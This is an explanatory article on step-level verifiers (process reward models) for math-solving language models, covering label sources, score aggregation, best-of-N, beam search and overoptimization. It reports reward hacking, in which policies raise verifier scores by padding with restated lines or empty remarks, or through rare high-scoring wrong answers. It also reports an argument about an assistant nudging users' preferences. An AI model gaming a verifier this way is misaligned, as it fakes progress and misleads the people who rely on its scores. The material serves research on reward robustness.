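# Optimizing against step-level verifiers in search and reinforcement learning

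## What step-level verifiers are and how they come to be optimized

A step-level verifier is a model or program that scores the individual steps of a written solution rather than only the final answer. Most of the solutions come from language models working on mathematics problems. Developers use the scores in search, to keep the highest-scoring solutions or partial solutions, and in training, to reward a model for writing steps that score well. Both uses optimize for the score, but a solution can score well without being correct.

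The policy is the language model that writes the solutions. A step is a unit of its text that gets its own score, and it usually ends at a line break or a tag. Researchers call the verifier a process reward model (PRM) when it is a neural network trained to score steps. An outcome reward depends only on the finished solution, usually on its final answer. It is a verifiable reward if a rule or program computes it, for instance by comparing the answer with a known one.

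Suppose Mira buys four pens at 3 dollars each and pays with a 20-dollar note. How much change does she get? The table shows two solutions with invented scores between 0 and 1, like those a PRM outputs.

| Step | Solution A | Score | Solution B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 × 3 = 12. | 0.80 | We want Mira's change from 20 dollars. | 0.98 |
| 2 | 20 − 12 = 8. | 0.80 | Each pen costs 3 dollars. | 0.98 |
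| 3 | The answer is 8. | 0.85 | So four pens cost 4 × 3 = 12 dollars. | 0.95 |
| 4 | | | Taking 12 from 20 leaves 6 dollars. | 0.40 |
| 5 | | | Mira gets 6 dollars back. | 0.90 |

Solution A is short and correct. Solution B starts with two lines that restate the problem. It makes an error at step 4, where the score drops, but the score is high again at the last line, which follows from that error.

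### The original case for scoring steps

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind made the first systematic comparison of the two approaches, using GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. They trained one model on final answers alone and another to imitate worked human solutions. The models had similar final-answer error rates, 23.5% and 22.3%. But when human raters read the solutions whose final answers were right, they found a faulty step in 19.8% of the first model's and 11.4% of the second's. One of these faulty solutions claimed that "there are 2 days in a day" but still reached the right number of face masks. The raters often disagreed, so the size of the gap between the models is uncertain.

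Six months later, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI moved to the harder competition problems of the MATH dataset. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), they found that a PRM picked out correct solutions more reliably than a reward model trained on outcomes. They did not train the solution-writing model against the PRM, so their result applies only to selecting solutions.

Both groups also hoped that process supervision would be safer. Lightman and colleagues argued that it directly rewards reasoning people endorse, while an outcome is an imperfect proxy that a model might learn to exploit. Uesato and colleagues added an argument about tampering. An assistant rewarded for the total satisfaction its users report could gain by nudging them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead rate each action as it comes, a later change in their preferences adds nothing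 to the reward for the action that caused it, so training doesn't favour the nudge. This removes an incentive that works through later consequences, but the model is still rewarded for writing steps that look good to the person or model rating them.

### Where step labels come from

A PRM learns from labelled steps. To build the PRM800K dataset, Lightman and colleagues had people label about 800,000 steps in 75,000 model-written solutions. Labellers marked a step neutral if it was correct, reasonable and easy to check, positive if it also made progress towards the solution, and negative otherwise. In the main phase, they stopped labelling a solution at its first negative step. When turning the labels into scores, the team counted neutral steps as positive, which worked slightly better. As a result, a line can earn full marks for being true without moving the solution forward, as the first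 two lines of Solution B do.

Human labels are expensive, and Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced them with sampling. A second model, the completer, starts from the step in question and finishes the solution several times, eight in their main runs. A program then compares each final answer with the known one. The soft label for the step is the share of continuations that end in the right answer:

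soft label = (continuations that reach the right answer) / N

The hard label is 1 if at least one continuation reaches the correct answer and 0 if none does. Suppose eight continuations start from step 4 of Solution B, and two of them correct the mistake and reach 8 dollars. The soft label is 2/8 = 0.25, but the hard label is 1, so the wrong step is labelled correct in the training data. On 160 GSM8K steps that the researchers labelled by hand, hard labels were right 86% of the time with four continuations and less often with more, probably because more attempts give more chances to recover from a wrong step by luck.

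On harder problems, a right answer at the end of a continuation is weaker evidence that any one step is correct. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, had experts read solutions by twelve open models. Among solutions with correct final answers, the experts found errors in 3.5% of those for GSM8K and 51.8% of those for Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems.

Labels can also come from another model's judgement. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) prompted a 32-billion-parameter model to check each solution 16 times without the known answer, then took a majority vote on every step. The votes agreed with the researchers' own labels on 89% of 788 steps, compared with 76% for a single check. Giving the checking model the known answer produced slightly worse training data than the vote. Rahman and colleagues attribute this to the model relying too heavily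 on the answer, so that it passed flawed steps when a solution's final answer was right and failed sound steps when it was wrong.

Agreement can be much lower when the question is whether a step is useful. *PRO-Step* (2026), which presents a method for training models to answer questions by searching documents, reports 84% agreement between a model's labels and the researchers' labels on 50 solutions. In a separate audit by a frontier model, kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement) was 0.82 on answer steps. It was 0.12 on intermediate reasoning steps, where the question was whether the text added useful new information. Those steps made up only a tenth of the audit, but they are where it would be hardest to tell useful work from padding, meaning content that raises the score without helping to solve the problem.

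### Correct so far, or likely to succeed

The label source determines what a score means. A score trained on human or model judgements estimates the probability that a step is correct. A score trained on sampled continuations estimates the probability that the policy will reach the right answer if it carries on from there. Chen, He and colleagues (2025), in *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals*, write the two as

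r(sᵢ, q) = p(sᵢ is correct | q)

V(s₁…sₜ, q) = E[p(â is correct | q)]

where q is the problem, sᵢ is a step, and the expectation E runs over the final answers â that the policy would go on to produce. Many researchers call a model of the second kind a value model, although the name PRM often covers both.

The two scores can differ in either direction. "Twenty is an even number" is correct, but it doesn't make Mira's problem any easier. Step 4 of Solution B is false, yet the policy might still recover from it. A sound opening to a difficult proof may have a low chance of success because the policy is too weak to finish the proof. When Chen and colleagues compared the two kinds of model on a benchmark of faulty steps, the correctness model was better at detecting errors in early steps, and the value model was better at detecting them in late steps.

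On easy mathematics the difference can almost vanish. Uesato and colleagues trained a reward model only on whether final answers were right, and its predictions matched human labels of step correctness 85% of the time, compared with 77% for the outcome labels it was trained on. They warned that this might not hold in other domains. The difference also matters for the safety case, because a success-probability score is outcome feedback spread over the steps. A step that improved the measured outcome by corrupting the measurement would score well, so the tampering argument does not carry over to this kind of score.

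### Turning step scores into one score

To choose between whole solutions, a search procedure needs one number for each. The aggregation rule supplies it. Applied to the two solutions above, the common rules give:

| Aggregation rule | Solution A (right) | Solution B (wrong) | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last step | 0.85 | 0.90 | B |
| Lowest step | 0.80 | 0.40 | A |
| Product | 0.54 | 0.33 | A |
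| Sum | 2.45 | 4.21 | B |
| Average | 0.82 | 0.84 | B |

Given the same step scores, three of the five rules rank the wrong solution first. The product and the minimum can also disagree. A correct six-step solution scoring 0.88 on every step beats Solution A on the minimum (0.88 against 0.80) but loses on the product (0.46 against 0.54). Lightman and colleagues used the product, interpreting it as the probability that every step is correct, and noted that it is slightly biased against solutions with more steps.

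The average has the opposite weakness. Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, work out what happens when someone appends m steps with mean score ū to a solution of k steps with mean score r̄. The average changes by

m/(k + m) × (ū − r̄)

Without its two opening lines, Solution B has three steps and an average score of 0.75. The opening lines, scored 0.98 each, raise that average by 2/5 × (0.98 − 0.75), or about 0.09, which is enough to put it above Solution A. Adding steps can never raise the minimum score. For this reason, Shihab and Afrin treat the aggregation rule as part of the system under test.

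The rule for combining step scores can also differ between search and training. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers commonly rank solutions by their lowest step score, while standard reinforcement learning credits a step with the sum of the rewards that follow.

### Fixed solutions and optimized ones

ProcessBench is the standard static test of a verifier. It holds 3,400 solutions, and the task is to identify the earliest wrong step in each or report that there is none. Zheng and colleagues accepted a label only when three experts agreed on it, and discarded about 30% of solutions because no three of the five experts agreed. They labeled only the first error because it is unclear whether the steps after it should count as correct. The last line of Solution B, for example, follows from step 4 but is false. To test a PRM, researchers use its scores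 to predict where the first error is. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), for example, counts the first step that scores below 0.5 as the predicted error. The main metric, F1, is the harmonic mean of accuracy on solutions with errors and accuracy on solutions without them, so a verifier that flags everything or nothing scores close to zero.

Results depend partly on what counts as an error. The labels in *LeanPRM* (2026), which come from a formal proof checker, mark the first step that lacks a justification. ProcessBench counts a gap in the reasoning as an error only if the solution fails without the missing piece. *LeanPRM* tentatively attributes most of its verifier's shortfall on ProcessBench to this difference, but does not test this explanation directly.

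The invented verifier in the pen problem would score perfectly on such a test, because it finds the error at step 4 of Solution B and passes every step of Solution A. But under three of the five aggregation rules, a search procedure using it would still select the wrong answer.

Something similar happens with real PRMs. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained PRMs on labels from each of the three sources. They tested each PRM on ProcessBench and by best-of-8, which means sampling eight complete solutions and keeping the one the PRM scores highest.

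| Source of labels | Training samples | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Another model's judgements | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| Human annotation (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

The order reverses between finding errors and best-of-8 selection. The one-point spread in best-of-8 is too small to support much of a conclusion, but a 16-point lead in finding errors evidently didn't improve selection. This is partly because best-of-8 counts only final answers, so it doesn't penalize a PRM for tolerating bad steps before a right answer. Taking the most common of the eight answers did better than all three, at 66.2%.

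Selection is already a mild form of optimization. The score that search or training raises is the proxy reward, and the quality it stands in for, here correct reasoning, is the true reward. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward in ways that leave the true reward unchanged or lower it. Goodhart's law is the general tendency of a measure to track its target less well once someone tries to raise the measure.

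A verifier can do well on a static test and still fail under optimization because of rare errors. Suppose a verifier gives low scores to 99% of wrong solutions and very high scores to the other 1%, and suppose the policy solves a certain hard problem once in 1,000 attempts. A static test would report 99% accuracy on wrong solutions. But among 1,000 samples, about ten wrong solutions would get very high scores and only about one solution would be right, so the highest-scoring solution would probably be wrong. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes the more general point that a reward model's good predictions on its training distribution do not guarantee good predictions on the distribution that an optimized policy produces. The way solutions are divided into steps can also change. Zheng and colleagues re-split their test solutions so that each step held a complete piece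 of reasoning, whereas a policy in training places its own line breaks.

Shihab and Afrin deliberately searched for such errors by editing correct GSM8K solutions to make the answer wrong and looking for edits that raised the score. Their main target was Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which Zhang and colleagues had released with better ProcessBench results than other open PRMs. Padding produced 44 successful edits when step scores were averaged, but only one when the lowest step score was used. The largest increase among the 44 was 0.294 on a scale from 0 to 1.

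Training puts more pressure on a verifier than selection does, because it changes what the policy writes. *Math-Shepherd* reports an early sign of this. Wang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning against their PRM, which raised its accuracy on MATH from 28.6% to 33.0%. Before that training, choosing among 256 solutions by PRM score beat majority voting on a 500-problem subset of MATH, 37.3% to 35.1%. Afterwards it lost, 41.1% to 42.3%. On GSM8K, the PRM's lead over majority voting shrank from 3.2 points to 1.0. The researchers attributed these changes to the PRM having become too weak for the improved policy. The figures are consistent with that explanation but do not by themselves establish reward hacking. Establishing it requires tracking both proxy reward and true accuracy throughout training, as *Reward Under Attack* (2026) does.

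## Choosing the best of many complete solutions

Best-of-N, the simplest search procedure that uses a verifier, samples N complete solutions independently and returns the one with the highest aggregated score. This optimizes the output against the verifier and changes it a great deal, even though the policy's weights stay the same. If the policy writes a certain solution once in 1,000 attempts and the verifier scores it above all others, best-of-64 returns it about 6% of the time.

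The usual measure of this shift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of how much more often the procedure returns a solution than the policy writes it. To compute it, rank all possible solutions by score and let u be the share of the policy's output that a solution outranks. For a single sample, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of N, the density of u is N·u^(N−1), and the average of log u is −1/N. The average logarithm of the density is therefore

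KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

With natural logarithms, the divergence is 4.16 − 0.98, or about 3.2 nats, for N = 64, and 5.9 nats for N = 1,000. The formula is exact only when ties and repeated solutions are negligible. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves upper bounds for the general case. For example, if a policy writes one of two solutions, each half the time, the divergence cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, at any N.

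### Why the winning score is too high

Suppose the verifier's score for a solution is its true quality plus a random error, and all N solutions are equally good. The errors alone then decide which solution wins. If they are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the winner's expected error is σ times the expected maximum of N standard normal draws:

| N | Expected error of the winner |
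|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.03σ |
| 16 | 1.77σ |
| 64 | 2.34σ |

A verifier whose scores are right on average still overrates the solution that best-of-N returns. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value.

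When solutions differ in quality, part of the winner's lead is real. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the split for normally distributed quality and error. The share of the winner's lead that reflects quality is

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

If quality and noise each have variance 1, the highest-scoring of 64 solutions scores about 3.3 above average, with half of that coming from quality and half from noise. Both halves keep growing with N, so this kind of noise makes the score exaggerate the gain but never makes extra samples harmful. Gao and colleagues measured a fall in quality, however, and concluded that their reward models also made other kinds of error.

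Rare, high-scoring errors that a static test can miss are enough to make best-of-N accuracy fall as N grows. Suppose a verifier ranks every correct solution above every wrong one, except that one sample in 1,000 is a wrong solution that gets the highest score of all. Best-of-N then succeeds if the N samples include a correct solution and none of these exceptions.

| N | Accuracy when 50% of samples are right | Accuracy when 1% of samples are right |
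|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1% |
| 10 | 99% | 9% |
| 100 | 90% | 57% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 37% |

The best N is about 9 for the easy problem and about 240 for the hard one. No single N suits both.

### The ceiling set by false acceptances

Some verifiers only pass or fail a solution, and the procedure returns any solution that passes. Suppose 10% of samples are right, and the verifier accepts 90% of right solutions and 5% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 samples it accepts 90 right and 45 wrong, so accepted answers are right two times in three. Drawing more samples makes it likelier that at least one passes (13.5% with one sample, 77% with ten), but accepted answers are still right only two times in three. In general, the share of accepted answers that are right is

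p·t / (p·t + (1 − p)·f)

where p is the share of samples that are right, t the acceptance rate for right solutions and f the acceptance rate for wrong ones. Raising t to 100% lifts the share only to 69%, while cutting f to 0.1% lifts it to 99%. If only 1% of samples are right, the original verifier's accepted answers are right just 15% of the time.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this ceiling in programming, with unit tests as the verifier. They took programs that passed two benchmarks' original tests and ran them on much larger hidden test suites. The programs from weaker models failed the hidden tests more often. Some of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, even with unlimited samples.

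The researchers then gave each correct program a value of 1 and each false acceptance a penalty of up to 8. The best number of attempts was often below ten, and sometimes zero. Problems that take many attempts tend to be hard ones, where a passing program is more likely to be wrong. The ceiling disappears only if the verifier never accepts a wrong solution, as with a proof checker.

### Accuracy as the number of samples grows

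Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) observed this decline in early work on verifiers for mathematics. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, they introduced GSM8K and trained a 6-billion-parameter verifier to predict, after each token, whether a solution would reach the right answer. Accuracy improved up to 400 samples per problem and then fell. They attributed the fall to the risk that a larger search finds "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier", and used 100 samples for most of their tests.

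Lightman and colleagues sampled up to 1,860 solutions per problem and saw no such decline with their PRM. The PRM chose a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 MATH problems, and its lead over majority voting and an outcome-trained reward model widened as the number of samples grew. On the easiest fifth of the problems, the outcome-trained model got slightly worse with more samples, while the PRM held steady.

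Their choice of training data probably helped. They retrained the PRM repeatedly, each time asking people to label the wrong-answer solutions that the current version scored highest. Best-of-N would wrongly return these solutions, so people were labeling the errors that matter most for selection.

Some wrong solutions still got past the PRM. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the question is how likely the bags are to match. The accepted solution counted 5 favourable cases out of 30. There are 10, because Bob then has two balls of the colour Alice moved and can return either. Since 1,860 samples amount to only 6.5 nats, performance could still start to decline with more samples.

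Gao and colleagues measured the whole curve, though for general instructions rather than mathematics. A 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model stood in for human judges, and its preferences served as training data for proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. As N grew, the gold score of the selected responses first rose and then fell, following

gold score = d(α − βd), where d = √KL

Here α and β depend on the proxy model. The formula, chosen using results for up to 1,000 samples, correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to the policy's average at twice that d, which means four times the divergence. If the peak were at N = 19 (2 nats), for example, the gain would be gone at about N = 8,100 (8 nats).

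Reinforcement learning also raised and then lowered the gold score, but moved much further from the starting policy in doing so. A given number of nats therefore corresponds to different amounts of optimization in search and in training.

Gao and colleagues found that training the proxy on more data raised the gold score, but they found no simple rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026). They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model, then used them to choose among up to 8,192 responses. At the best N for each proxy, the gain in gold score grew in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies √(log M) by only 1.4.

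Their theory limits the gain to a multiple of √min(log M, KL). Once the KL divergence passes roughly log M, further selection cannot raise this limit and risks overoptimization. Using log M without the square root fit the data almost as well (R² of 0.990 against 0.992), so the evidence is stronger for slow growth than for the exact formula.

### Harm on easy questions

Selecting solutions with a real reward model hurts accuracy on easy problems first, as in the invented example. In *Fixing the Broken Compass*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) sorted 500 MATH problems by how often the policy solved them in ten attempts, then compared best-of-32 with majority voting, which returns the most common of the 32 answers. Best-of-32 did worse than voting on the easiest problems and better on the hardest. On an easy problem, most samples agree on the right answer, so a verifier can add little and can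 still pick one of the few wrong ones.

As N grew, the selected answer switched from right to wrong more often, and reward models caused more of these switches than voting did. The wrong answers with the highest scores mostly appeared fewer than five times among the samples. Li and colleagues suggest that reward models handle rare responses badly because their training data contains few like them. The finding fits that explanation but doesn't establish it, since wrong answers to mathematics problems tend to differ from one another anyway. Their temperature test adds some support, because sampling at a higher temperature, which makes solutions more varied, steadily lowered best-of-N accuracy, while voting accuracy stayed fairly steady until the temperature was very high.

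### Stopping in time, or selecting less greedily

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, explain the decline by the verifier's mean squared error, ε², on solutions sampled from the policy. Best-of-N can return a solution up to N times as often as the policy generates it, so it can multiply that error by up to N. The loss in true reward is at most about √(N·ε²), and they construct cases where it is that large. If ε is 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, the bound is about 0.08 at N = 64 and 0.8 at N = 6,400. If N is too small, the samples may not include a good solution.

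Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, sets a cut-off and returns a solution with probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the cut-off, so one extreme score gets only a limited share of the probability. The researchers prove that this method has a guarantee that does not weaken as N grows. On GSM8K, best-of-N accuracy rose and then fell, while their method's accuracy did not decline.

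Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, propose a simpler rule that samples N solutions and picks one at random from the top 1/M of them. However large N is, this rule returns any given solution at most about M times as often as the policy generates it. With the invented verifier above, picking at random from the top 10 of 1,000 gives 90% accuracy on the easy problem and about 81% on the hard one, while best-of-1,000 gives 37% on both.

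The two papers disagree about whether plain best-of-N is good enough when N is well chosen. Huang and colleagues judge methods by expected true reward and find that best-of-N can fall short even at its best N. Sriraman and Block judge them by win rate, the chance that the returned response beats an ordinary one. They measure the verifier by its selection error, the chance that it ranks two responses in the wrong order, which developers can also audit before training. Under these measures, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is as good as any method, up to a logarithmic factor. This disagreement matters less for mathematics problems, because Huang and colleagues also find best-of-N with a well-chosen N optimal when an answer is either right or wrong. Choosing N is still difficult in practice.

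Khalaf and colleagues' algorithm, HedgeTune, finds the peak from samples that have both verifier scores and true scores. The curve has at most one turning point as N grows if true quality changes direction at most once as the verifier's score rises. Their paper states this as a theorem for any true reward, which is too strong. Suppose the right solutions are those in the top 1% by score and those between the 50th and 90th percentiles. Accuracy is then 41% at N = 1, 61% at N = 5, 30% at N = 20 and 99% at N = 500, so a developer who stopped at the first peak would miss the higher accuracy at large N.

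Other variants also rely less on the highest score. Soft best-of-N, which Khalaf and colleagues tune with the same algorithm, picks a solution with probability proportional to e^(λ × score). A small λ makes the choice nearly random, while a large one gives ordinary best-of-N. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes versions that penalize distance from the policy's usual output. It also cites an experiment by Dubois and colleagues in which best-of-N got worse beyond 16 samples when 25% of the preference labels were noise, a level similar to the disagreement among human annotators.

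### Aggregation rules and voting

The rule for combining a step-level verifier's scores determines how much luck can contribute to a solution's score. Suppose each step score has an independent error with standard deviation σ. If only the last step counts, luck adds an average of 2.34σ to the highest score among 64 equally good solutions. Averaging over nine steps cuts this to 0.78σ, but a single wrong step then lowers the solution's score by only a ninth of the drop in that step's score.

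Ranking solutions by their lowest step score keeps the full drop caused by a bad step, but it penalizes length. In a correct solution, the lowest of 4 scoring errors by the verifier is on average 1.03σ below zero, and the lowest of 16 is 1.77σ below. Long correct solutions therefore tend to lose to short ones. Real scoring errors within a solution are probably correlated, which would make averaging less effective at reducing noise and would shrink the penalty on length.

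These differences barely affected Lightman and colleagues' results. Best-of-1,860 accuracy was 78.2% with the product and 77.6% with the minimum. When neutral steps counted as negative, the figures were 77.4% and 77.8%. But the solutions were ordinary samples from a model that had not been trained against the PRM. The choice of rule matters much more when someone searches for weaknesses, as Shihab and Afrin did with padding.

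Voting reduces the role of luck by pooling solutions that reach the same final answer. Score-weighted voting adds up their scores and returns the answer with the largest total. Suppose four solutions reach the right answer with scores of 0.7 and one reaches a wrong answer with 0.99. Best-of-N returns the wrong answer, while weighted voting returns the right one, by 2.8 to 0.99. As N grows, each answer's total approaches N times its frequency times its average score, so a single lucky score stops mattering. But a common mistake can win. If the policy reaches a wrong answer ten times as often as the right one, the right solutions must score more than ten times as high on average to win.

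Li and colleagues' accuracy figures on MATH show mixed benefits from weighting:

| Selection method | Qwen2.5-3B (%) | Llama3.1-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 64 | 57 |
| Best-of-N, outcome reward model | 65 | 47 |
| Weighted best-of-N, outcome reward model | 67 | 53 |
| Best-of-N, PRM | 61 | 62 |
| Weighted best-of-N, PRM | 60 | 62 |

Weighting recovered six of the ten points that the outcome reward model lost to majority voting on Llama3.1-8B, but it made almost no difference with the PRM. Lightman and colleagues also saw no noticeable gain from it. Weighting seems to help most where selecting by score alone works badly.

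Cobbe and colleagues combined verifier scores with voting by letting only the highest-scoring solutions vote. With 100 samples, the best results came from letting the top three to five vote, and with 3,200, from about the top 30. The verifier removes most of the common mistakes, and the vote protects against a single wrong solution with a very high score. Voting needs final answers that a program can match, so it can't be applied directly to written proofs.

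## Beam search and tree search guided by step scores

Best-of-N consults the verifier only after the policy has finished its solutions. Beam search uses step scores earlier, to decide which unfinished solutions to continue. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, ran the loop like this:

1. Sample N first steps from the policy.
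2. Score each one with the PRM.
3. Keep the N/M with the highest scores.
4. Sample M next steps for each of these, which gives N partial solutions again, and go back to scoring.

With N = 16 and M = 4, the search drops 12 of its 16 partial solutions in every round. It ends when the solutions are complete or after 40 rounds, and score-weighted voting then picks the answer.

The potential gain is large. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, the policy gets each step right half the time, and it never recovers from a mistake. Only one complete solution in 1,024 is right, so eight samples include a right one less than 1% of the time. If a perfect verifier instead chooses among eight candidates at each step, the policy writes the same amount of text, but the search succeeds 96% of the time because it needs only one right candidate per step. With an imperfect verifier, how much of this gain remains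 depends on the verifier's mistakes.

### Lookahead and Monte Carlo tree search

A partial solution's current score may not reliably predict how the solution will turn out. In lookahead search, the policy writes up to k more steps after each candidate, and the search uses the PRM's score at the end of this continuation to decide whether to keep the candidate. Beam search is lookahead search with k = 0. Looking three steps ahead takes about four times as much computation per candidate.

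Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) builds a tree of partial solutions over many rounds. Each round starts at the problem and moves down the tree, favouring steps with high average scores or few visits. At the end of that path it adds a new step, scores it, and updates the averages of all the steps above it. The search can therefore return to a step that scored badly at first. Snell and colleagues describe their lookahead search as MCTS without the random exploration. They considered that exploration more useful for training a verifier than for using a trained one.

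Verifier scores may be too coarse for this kind of search. *Aligning Tree-Search Policies with Fixed Token Budgets in Test-Time Scaling of LLMs* (2026) recorded the scores that one PRM, GenPRM-7B, gave during tree search on hard competition problems. Most were close to 0 or 1, so they barely distinguished one promising partial solution from another.

### Why search puts more pressure on the verifier

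Beam search selects among candidates at every step, while best-of-N selects once among complete solutions. Suppose a solution has ten steps, and the search samples four candidates at each step and keeps the best. By the formula for best-of-N, each choice adds log 4 − 3/4, or 0.64 nats, of divergence from the policy, so ten choices add 6.4 nats if ties and repeated steps are negligible. Best-of-4 generates the same amount of text but makes only one choice, so it diverges by only 0.64 nats. Best-of-N would need about 1,600 complete solutions to reach 6.4 nats.

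Beam search also cannot return to a partial solution it has dropped. If each round has a 95% chance of keeping at least one path that can still succeed, the search has a 64% chance of losing every such path within 20 rounds.

Comparing partial solutions by their step scores can be unfair, because solutions with the same number of steps may have made different amounts of progress. If a search on the problem about Mira's change keeps only the higher-scoring of the opening lines from Solutions A and B, it keeps the restatement of the question (0.98) and drops the useful line, "4 × 3 = 12" (0.80).

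*Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) proves that pruning can lose the right answer even without a PRM. The beam search it studies works token by token, keeping the partial solutions that are most probable under the policy, and a reward model then selects among the finished ones. The paper constructs a problem in which the right next token always has probability 1/C. With up to C²/16 samples per token, the search still loses the right answer at least half the time, because rare wrong tokens displace it from the beam. For C = 50, that is 156 samples per token. Discarding tokens that appear too rarely among the samples reduces the number needed to roughly proportional to C, provided the right path is more probable than the alternatives at every stage.

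### Where beam search beat best-of-N, and where it lost

Snell and colleagues made the best-known early comparison, using a PaLM 2 model and 500 MATH problems. They first tried a PRM trained on PRM800K, but even best-of-N exploited it easily. They suspected this was because the GPT-4 solutions in that dataset differed from their own model's solutions, so they trained a new PRM on their model's solutions, sampling 16 continuations from each step.

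Beam search clearly beat best-of-N with small budgets, but its lead shrank as the budget grew towards 256 solutions, and it often fell behind. The researchers then ran the policy 2,048 times on each problem and sorted the problems into five groups by success rate.

| Difficulty group | Result as the budget rose from 4 to 256 |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 (easiest) | Beam search lost accuracy; best-of-N did not |
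| 3 and 4 | Beam search consistently beat best-of-N |
| 5 (hardest) | No method made much progress |

Their explanation is that the verifier is mostly right on easy problems, so further optimization mainly amplifies its remaining errors. On harder problems, the policy rarely reaches the right answer on its own, and step scores can help it get there.

Some of the solutions that search found support this account. A few were only one or two steps long, and others ended in repetition. In one repetitive solution, two steps of calculation that lead to the correct answer score 0.60 and 0.87. The lines after it, which include "And we're done!" twice, mostly score about 0.9. This PRM estimates the chance of reaching the right answer, and empty remarks after a right answer do not lower that chance, so these scores are not exactly mistakes. But they show that a search can keep finding high scores without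 doing any more mathematics.

Lookahead search generally did worst for a given budget. The 2024 paper attributes this to both the compute used by the extra steps and stronger exploitation of the PRM, while the 2025 conference version by Snell, Lee and colleagues mentions only the compute. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations because the extra steps count towards the budget. The conference version also reports broadly similar patterns across difficulty groups for two more PaLM 2 models.

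### When repeated sampling overtakes guided search

Yu, Li and Wang (*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, 2025) tested whether guided search finds right answers that plain sampling misses. They measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one finished solution is right. Coverage does not reflect the difficulty of choosing the final answer, so it suits tasks with a reliable final check, such as formal proofs.

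The experiments used two 7-billion-parameter policies, Mistral and DeepSeekMath, on GSM8K and MATH. One verifier was a value model trained on final answers, and the other was a PRM trained on the *Math-Shepherd* data. At each step, search considered eight candidates for every solution it would finish, so it generated roughly eight times as much text as repeated sampling for the same number of finished solutions. This gives search an advantage in the comparison.

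Search was well ahead of repeated sampling when each produced a single finished solution. On GSM8K, PRM-guided search led by more than 20% at one solution, but it was behind at 16 solutions and trailed by about 5% at 32. On MATH, repeated sampling overtook search guided by the value model at only four solutions. At 32, it led that search by about 20% and PRM-guided search by nearly 30%.

The results for DeepSeekMath by official MATH difficulty level show the change in coverage from using search, in percent:

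| Verifier and number of solutions | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value model, 1 | +11.6 | +23.0 | +21.3 | +17.7 | +7.0 |
| Value model, 32 | −3.1 | −6.0 | −15.6 | −19.3 | −23.9 |
| PRM, 1 | +8.5 | +18.9 | +12.1 | +13.5 | +2.5 |
| PRM, 32 | −11.6 | −24.4 | −42.5 | −43.8 | −37.8 |

At 32 solutions, search hurt results most on hard problems, whereas Snell and colleagues found that it helped there. The first result is for coverage, which gives full credit if any one of 32 independent solutions is correct, even if no verifier would have picked it. Snell and colleagues counted only each method's selected answer, so best-of-N got no credit for correct solutions it didn't choose.

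To find out why search failed, Yu and colleagues examined the problems that search with the value model left unsolved. They called a partial solution valid if at least one of several continuations (four on GSM8K, 16 on MATH) reached the right answer. In 77% to 89% of the failures, the policy had produced valid partial solutions at some step, but the search had kept none of them. In the rest, the policy had produced no valid ones. Lucky recoveries may make the 77% to 89% figure somewhat too high, as they do with hard labels. Most of the wrong pruning happened when few candidates were valid. Giving the verifier more first steps to choose from, up to 256, helped little and sometimes made it less likely to keep a valid one.

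The researchers reduced the problem by sampling candidates with probabilities that rose with their scores, which made the search 1.6 to 11.8 percentage points more likely to keep a valid path. On MATH, the best setting they tried made selection almost independent of the verifier's scores. For scores between 0 and 1, the top candidate was at most 1.1 times as likely to be kept as the bottom one. This may be because the highest-scoring candidates resemble one another, so they tend to fail together. The researchers measured the gain only in single rounds of selection and did not report how much it improved finished searches. They also did not test larger verifiers or more training data, and noted that the *Math-Shepherd* labels were noisy and sometimes missing.

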